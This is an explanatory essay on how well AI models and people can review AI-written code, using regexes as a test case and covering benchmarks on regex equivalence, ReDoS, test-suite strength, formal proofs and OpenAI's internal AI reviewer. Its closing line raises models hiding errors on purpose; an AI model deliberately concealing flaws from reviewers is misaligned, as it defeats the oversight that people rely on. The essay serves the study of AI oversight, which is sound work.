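Their last study used linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, such as "the red light is on in exactly one state". Fifty people used PICK without seeing the formulas, so they didn't need to know the notation. They reached the right formula in 84 of 150 cases (56%). In two earlier studies of the same problems, people trained in the notation were right 43% and 44% of the time.

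The comparison gives PICK an advantage, because the trained people had to write a formula, while the novices chose from a set that included the correct one. The novices were also clearly ahead on only one of the three problems. More usefully, participants who reached the right formula needed a median of 8 judgments with three candidates, 16 with seven and 14 with nine. Each judgment counts for or against every candidate at once, so adding candidates need not add much work.

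### AI models comparing two regexes

Many tools that translate English into a formal language use one model to check another's output. Prasad and colleagues object that both models may share a misconception, and that neither can correct a request that fails to say what the user meant. A human reviewer who sees only the request can't correct it either. Experiments could test whether models share misconceptions, but none of the PICK studies deliberately used an AI overseer.

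*RegexPSPACE* comes nearer to measuring one. Its researchers gave language models pairs of regexes and asked whether each pair was equivalent. Half the pairs were. Calling a pair "not equivalent" corresponds to flagging a faulty regex, so the results translate into the terms used here. The paper reports accuracy and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the answer "equivalent". Because the two kinds of pair are equally common, those scores together determine the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The table gives both for models that almost always produced an answer, after seeing five worked examples:

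| Model | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 88% | 97% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69% | 79% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66% | 40% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 59% | 92% | 74% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 57% | 94% | 79% |

Phi-4 caught nearly as many of the differing pairs as gpt-oss-20b did, but only because it called almost everything different. The paper notes a general bias towards "not equivalent". Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the opposite bias and missed 60% of the differing pairs. It still had higher accuracy than the larger Coder model, which caught more than twice as many of those pairs. The five worked examples in the prompt made the 7B model more lenient. Without them, it flagged about 73% of the differing pairs and 56% of the equivalent ones.

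More reasoning didn't reliably help. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b failed to give a usable verdict on 35% of the pairs, often because it repeated itself or reached its token limit. When it did answer, it was right about 97% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 36% of the pairs, a lower score than it would have got by always giving the same answer, largely because it failed to answer 35% of them.

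These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and the regexes are short and use four letters, so the scores don't indicate what the strongest current models can do. The ranking of accuracy against detection is more likely to hold as models change.

### Rewriting a regex without changing it

Jin and colleagues presented a related benchmark at the EACL conference in March 2026, in which the model has to find the shortest regex equivalent to a given one rather than give a verdict. This tests an ability that an overseer needs, since a model that accidentally changes which strings the regex matches has missed a difference between the two regexes.

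Qwen2.5-72B did best of the five open models in the main test. Given five worked examples, it found a shortest equivalent for 23% of the regexes and some equivalent for 54%. Most wrong answers were valid regexes that matched a different set of strings. In a typical mistake, GPT-4o was given a regex equivalent to `a|b|(a|b)(b|c)` and answered `a|(a|b)(b|c)`, which accepts all the same strings except "b". An overseer comparing the two could easily miss the difference.

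Reasoning models did far better. Jin and colleagues gave three commercial models 100 short regexes and 100 longer ones, and counted how often the answer was equivalent to the original:

| Model | Short regexes | Longer regexes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 47% | 2% |
| OpenAI o1 (2024) | 98% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 100% | 87% |

The longer regexes can have about a hundred operators and symbols, far more than most developers write. A model can return an equivalent regex by changing very little, so high scores for equivalence are easier to get than high scores for finding the shortest version. Even so, a model released in 2024 scored 86%, which is strong evidence that language models can do this kind of work.

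Smaller models trained on the task learned to handle short regexes but not longer ones. After training, Qwen2.5-7B gave answers that matched the same strings as the original for 98.9% of the short regexes but only 1.2% of the longer ones. Given 20 equivalent versions of a regex, all with the same shortest form, 70B-scale models without this training found that form for only about four versions on average. An overseer with that weakness would pass or fail a regex depending on how its author wrote it.

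The length effect is consistent with broader results. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) reports that models succeed less often on formal-language tasks that take a program longer to solve, and when they reason for longer. The paper interprets the second result as a sign that models are struggling in repetitive loops. But harder problems also require more reasoning, so the correlation alone doesn't show that longer reasoning makes models less successful.

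### A measurement, not a safeguard

An exact checker can determine whether two classical regexes are equivalent, usually in a moment. The best model in the equivalence table wrongly judged a fifth of the equivalent pairs to be different, so a developer who has both regexes is better off using the checker than a language model.

Because the checker has already supplied the right answer, researchers can score the model's every miss and false alarm without relying on another reviewer's opinion. Software can also generate as many new pairs as they want. If the model can run code, it may call a checker itself, and the test then measures whether it does so.

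Someone reviewing AI-written code has a regex and a request in English, rather than two regexes to compare. Software can label these cases too, if researchers have a trusted reference regex and keep it from the overseer. A developer usually has no reference, so the exact checker has nothing to compare the regex with. PICK gets around this by generating several candidates. The software finds where they differ, which it does perfectly, and the person decides what was meant.

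### AI models and ReDoS

There is little evidence on how well AI overseers spot slow regexes. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, struggled with ReDoS more than with most security problems. ReDoS was one of a few vulnerabilities that the model failed to recognize even when the researchers asked about it directly. *WildCode Revisited* gives no detection rate, and a model that misses a fault in a few programs may still catch it in others. The model tested also dates from 2023.

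Real conversations in which ChatGPT didn't mention ReDoS are even weaker evidence, because the model might have recognized the problem if asked.

In the more recent repair experiment by Sung and colleagues, pointing GPT-5 to the faulty part of a slow regex barely improved its repairs, so it may have been able to find the fault without help. But ReDoSHunter had flagged every regex in advance, so GPT-5 never had to tell a slow regex from a safe one, and the experiment could not show whether it would wrongly flag safe ones.

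## Whether results on regexes carry over to other code

Regexes are a small part of the code that models write, so an error rate or detection rate measured on them is more useful if it also helps us estimate the rate for other code. The results may carry over because regexes are working code, people ask for them in vague terms, and they can pass tests despite having errors. But they may not, because regexes are short and stateless, have no dependencies, are common in training data, and have hard-to-read notation.

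### What regexes share with other code

Regexes are certainly working code, since Davis and colleagues collected more than half a million of them from public projects. This is less true of the regexes in benchmarks, because a grammar generated most of those in the larger datasets. A model that does well on them may still fail on real ones.

Vague requests are a problem for both regexes and other code. About a fifth of the descriptions in StructuredRegex were clearly ambiguous. Many tasks in SWE-bench also had descriptions that allowed several readings, with tests that accepted only one. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

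Wrong answers can also pass tests in both regexes and other code. In one of Ye and colleagues' regex datasets, about one in eight of the answers that passed their tests was wrong. In Ma and colleagues' study of ordinary code, nearly a third of the answers that passed their tests failed a further one. The two rates can't be compared, because each depends on the model and on how thorough the tests were.

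### What sets regexes apart

The median regex in Davis and colleagues' collection was 15 to 20 characters long, while tasks in SWE-Bench Pro require changes to 107 lines in four files on average, according to *SWE-ABS*. Regexes also keep no data from one match to the next, but most programs store data that changes as they run. A regex study can't measure mistakes in handling that data.

Length itself probably makes generated code more likely to fail. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues had models write programs with proofs of correctness, and found that longer solutions failed more often. Harder tasks also need longer solutions, so length may not be the only cause. Jin and colleagues found that longer regexes also failed more often, but even their longer ones had only about a hundred operators and symbols.

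Regexes differ more clearly from other code in their dependencies. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A change to the function `escape()` also required a change to `urlize()`, a function that turns web addresses into links. The developers' tests checked only the output of `escape()`, so a patch that left out the second change passed them all. A regex also depends somewhat on the code around it, which determines whether matching is full or partial, but a reviewer can check a regex without reading thousands of lines of other code.

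Reviewers of ordinary code need context from the rest of the codebase. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own code. They found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. A test on regexes would not measure how well a reviewer finds the relevant code.

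The possibility that models saw the answers in training is a weaker objection, because it applies to other code too. GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced 190 of 762 RegExLib regexes exactly, which suggests memorization. Similarly, OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified partly because models had increasingly been exposed to its tasks and solutions in training. Regexes have an advantage, since software can generate new ones together with exact answers.

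Regex notation is hard for people to read, but other formal languages cause similar trouble. Without PICK, at most 46% of participants chose the right access-control policy. Models have trouble with notation too. In *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), all ten models tested did worse at writing programs from a formal specification than from an English description. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.5% to 77.4%. A common mistake was copying types that exist only in the specification language into the program, which then failed to compile even if its algorithm was correct. Some regex errors are also mistakes of notation, and these may not predict how well a model writes Python.

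### Why exact checking is impossible for programs in general

An equivalence check can decide whether any two classical regexes match the same strings, but no algorithm can decide whether any two programs give the same results. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem states that if a property concerns what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. Giving the same results as a reference program is such a property.

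The proof is short. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program sorts lists correctly. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program that does two things when it receives a list:

1. It runs P on x and ignores the result.
2. It sorts the list correctly and returns it.

The new program sorts every list correctly if P eventually stops on x, and never returns anything if P runs forever. So the checker's result for the new program would show whether P stops on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program and input, so the checker can't exist.

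The theorem does not apply to classical regexes because they can be converted to DFAs, which have finitely many states and always stop at the end of the string. A real computer also has finite memory, so in principle software could check every state the computer can reach. But one kilobyte of memory can hold 2⁸¹⁹² values, far too many to search.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove a particular program correct. Researchers who need right answers for ordinary code use larger test suites, proofs against a formal specification, or planted or labelled errors.

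### Larger test suites

A failed test proves a program wrong only if the test's expectation was right, and a passed test leaves every other input unchecked.

*SWE-ABS* shows how much more a stronger set of tests can find. Its system takes a task's correct patch and has a language model write tests for the code related to it. The model then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and adds tests that reject them. To avoid rejecting good patches, the system has language models vote three times on whether each supposedly wrong patch behaves differently from the correct one.

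The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches by 30 leading coding agents, all of which had passed the original tests in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. An earlier system for adding tests, UTBoost, had rejected only 105 of the same patches. So the number of subtle errors found depends heavily on how thorough the tests are, and even 2,184 may be too low.

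Adding tests for specific mistakes helped more than adding tests to run more of the code. The system's initial tests caught at least one bad patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines the initial tests had not reached raised this to 198, and adding tests based on the wrong patches raised it to 251. Those last tests work much like distinguishing strings, since each separates a wrong program from the right one.

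The researchers examined 100 rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. GPT-5's two date regexes contain both kinds of mistake.

Stronger tests can also reject correct code. On 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the reference patch, and the researchers had to correct them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a study of 177 patches that had been judged correct, 45 of which were written differently from the developer's. Software can recognize a correct classical regex however it is written, but for patches like these someone has to decide whether a difference matters.

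### Proofs against a formal specification

A proof establishes that a program meets its specification, which usually consists of preconditions on the input and postconditions on the output. It covers every permitted input, which no test suite can do. Dafny, Verus and Lean can check such proofs.

VeriContest has 1,006 programming-contest problems, each with an English description, a specification, a correct program in the language Rust, a proof checked by Verus, and tests. These are the scores of three of the ten models, with one attempt per problem:

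| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the program from the description | 97.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| Write the specification from the description | 57.2% | 27.2% | 22.6% |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 13.8% | 12.5% | 12.9% |
| Do all three from the description | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

The low proof scores are already out of date. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated the specifications and programs for 1,007 problems from an earlier version of the benchmark into 1,325 Lean theorems. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, at a median cost of $1.20 each. They could run Lean without limit and correct their mistakes. The researchers also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 on the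 first attempt and 49 within ten.

Those experiments supplied the specification, so they don't show whether current models can write a good one. People find it difficult too. At least two experts reviewed each problem in VeriContest, but Xie and colleagues found 60 incomplete postconditions by testing them on wrong outputs. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The original postcondition accepted −9 and −8 as an answer.

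Software also can't reliably compare two specifications. To score a model's postconditions, Xie and colleagues turned them into programs where possible and ran them on correct and incorrect outputs. Like other test scores, the result can miss errors that the chosen outputs don't expose.

Bursuc and colleagues found similar problems in their benchmark of 12,504 specifications, many of which language models had translated from one formal language to another. They tried nine models and counted a task as solved if at least one succeeded. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These results date from 2025, and current models would probably do much better. In a sample of the successes that the researchers inspected, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

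A verifier may accept a program whose specification requires almost nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to recreate an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny. On a standard set of short exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. For most of the accepted programs, Dafny had checked properties such as whether the program stops, but not whether it does the task.

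Their own system requires a postcondition tied to a specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark, as did 14.8% on VeriContest's LeetCode problems. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but faults in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could explain some of the failures. Of the 1,316 verified LeetCode programs that passed the tests, only 535 (41%) also had specifications that passed VeriContest's checks.

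A proof is therefore only as good as its specification. A reference regex can also be wrong, but it either matches or rejects every string, while a specification can be so loose that correct and incorrect programs both satisfy it.

### Planted and labelled errors

Researchers can also collect code with known errors and measure how many a reviewer finds. They judge the reviewer against labels, which may come from a person, from tests or from how the researchers introduced the errors. A reviewer who finds a real error that nobody labelled gets no credit and may be marked wrong.

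Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. The programming part, Python650, has three tasks. In the simplest, the model judges whether a program solves a problem. In another, it judges someone else's argument about whether a program is correct, and explains what is wrong with the argument. The hardest task uses only arguments that reach the right verdict but fail to identify the program's actual errors. The highest possible F1 score is 1:

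| Task | Measure | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a program | F1 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Judge an argument about a program | F1 | 0.970 | 0.890 |
| Explain the flaw in a wrong argument | share correct | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Explain the flaw in an argument with the right verdict | share correct | 40.1% | 26.4% |

With 316 correct and 317 flawed programs, an F1 of 0.981 means about 12 wrong verdicts. Even if all 12 were missed errors, the detection rate would be about 96%. In PICK's control group, only 26% noticed that every date regex was faulty. This much lower rate doesn't show that regexes are harder to check than Python, because the people, tasks and errors were all different.

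The results also show that a reviewer can reach the right verdict without finding the real fault, which a score based only on verdicts would not show. But the scores for explanations are less certain, because a version of Claude Sonnet decided whether each explanation matched the expert's, and the experts often disagreed. A claim about a regex is easier to check, because a single distinguishing string can settle it.

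In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find the best of several programs by writing tests for them. They used two standard sets of Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, in versions with many added tests. For each exercise they collected five solutions, one that passed every test and four that failed different shares of them. GPT-4o wrote most of the solutions, and the researchers sometimes asked it for partly incorrect ones.

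Each model then wrote ten tests per exercise, and the researchers ranked the solutions by how many tests each passed. Picking at random would find the best solution 20% of the time. With tests written by OpenAI's o3-mini, the ranking put the best solution first for 88.2% of HumanEval exercises and 79.9% of MBPP exercises. More tests helped some models. DeepSeek-R1's score on HumanEval rose from 83.8% with ten tests to 91.6% with a larger number.

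All the models wrote worse tests when they could see a solution that might be wrong. They tended to treat the solution's behavior as correct, even when told not to. An AI reviewer might therefore do better by writing its tests before it reads the code.

These scores don't measure how well models catch subtle errors, because every wrong solution in the benchmark fails at least one of the existing tests. The share of tests passed is also a rough measure of quality, as Kim and colleagues' regexes showed.

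### An AI reviewer at work

OpenAI's use of AI review is closer to ordinary software work than any of these benchmarks. By late 2025, a model trained for code review checked every proposed change to the company's internal code. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on changes written by people.

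These figures are not detection rates, because nobody knows how many errors the changes contained. An author may also fix something that was not wrong or ignore a comment that was right. The lower figure for Codex could mean that the reviewer is worse at checking AI-written code, or that the two groups of changes differed.

Trębacz and colleagues measured the share of known problems that the reviewer found. It found more of them in human-written code than in code by Codex. But the known problems were ones that an earlier AI reviewer had commented on and people had confirmed. The test therefore leaves out any errors that the earlier model missed, which may be the hardest to find.

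OpenAI also deliberately accepted a lower detection rate in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A reviewer that follows this rule should stay silent about an error if it is unsure and the likely damage is small. The same model's detection rate can therefore vary with its instructions, for both regexes and other code.

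Even experts struggle to supply the right answers. Trębacz (2025) said in a talk that experienced engineers found it very hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. She once took an hour to discover that a comment she had thought was wrong was correct.

### No measured link

None of the studies described here reports how a model's or reviewer's results on regexes correlate with its results on other code. There is therefore no basis for assuming, for example, that a model with half another model's error rate on regexes will make half as many mistakes in Python.

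Results from other tasks suggest caution even about using regexes to rank models. When Recchia and colleagues tested how well models explained errors, the ranking of o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 reversed between programming and science. A model that does better on one programming task can also do worse on a related one. In VeriContest, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote correct programs more often than Gemini 3 Flash (92% against 53%) but correct specifications less often (12% against 23%).

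Accidental errors are also a poor guide to errors that a model hides on purpose.
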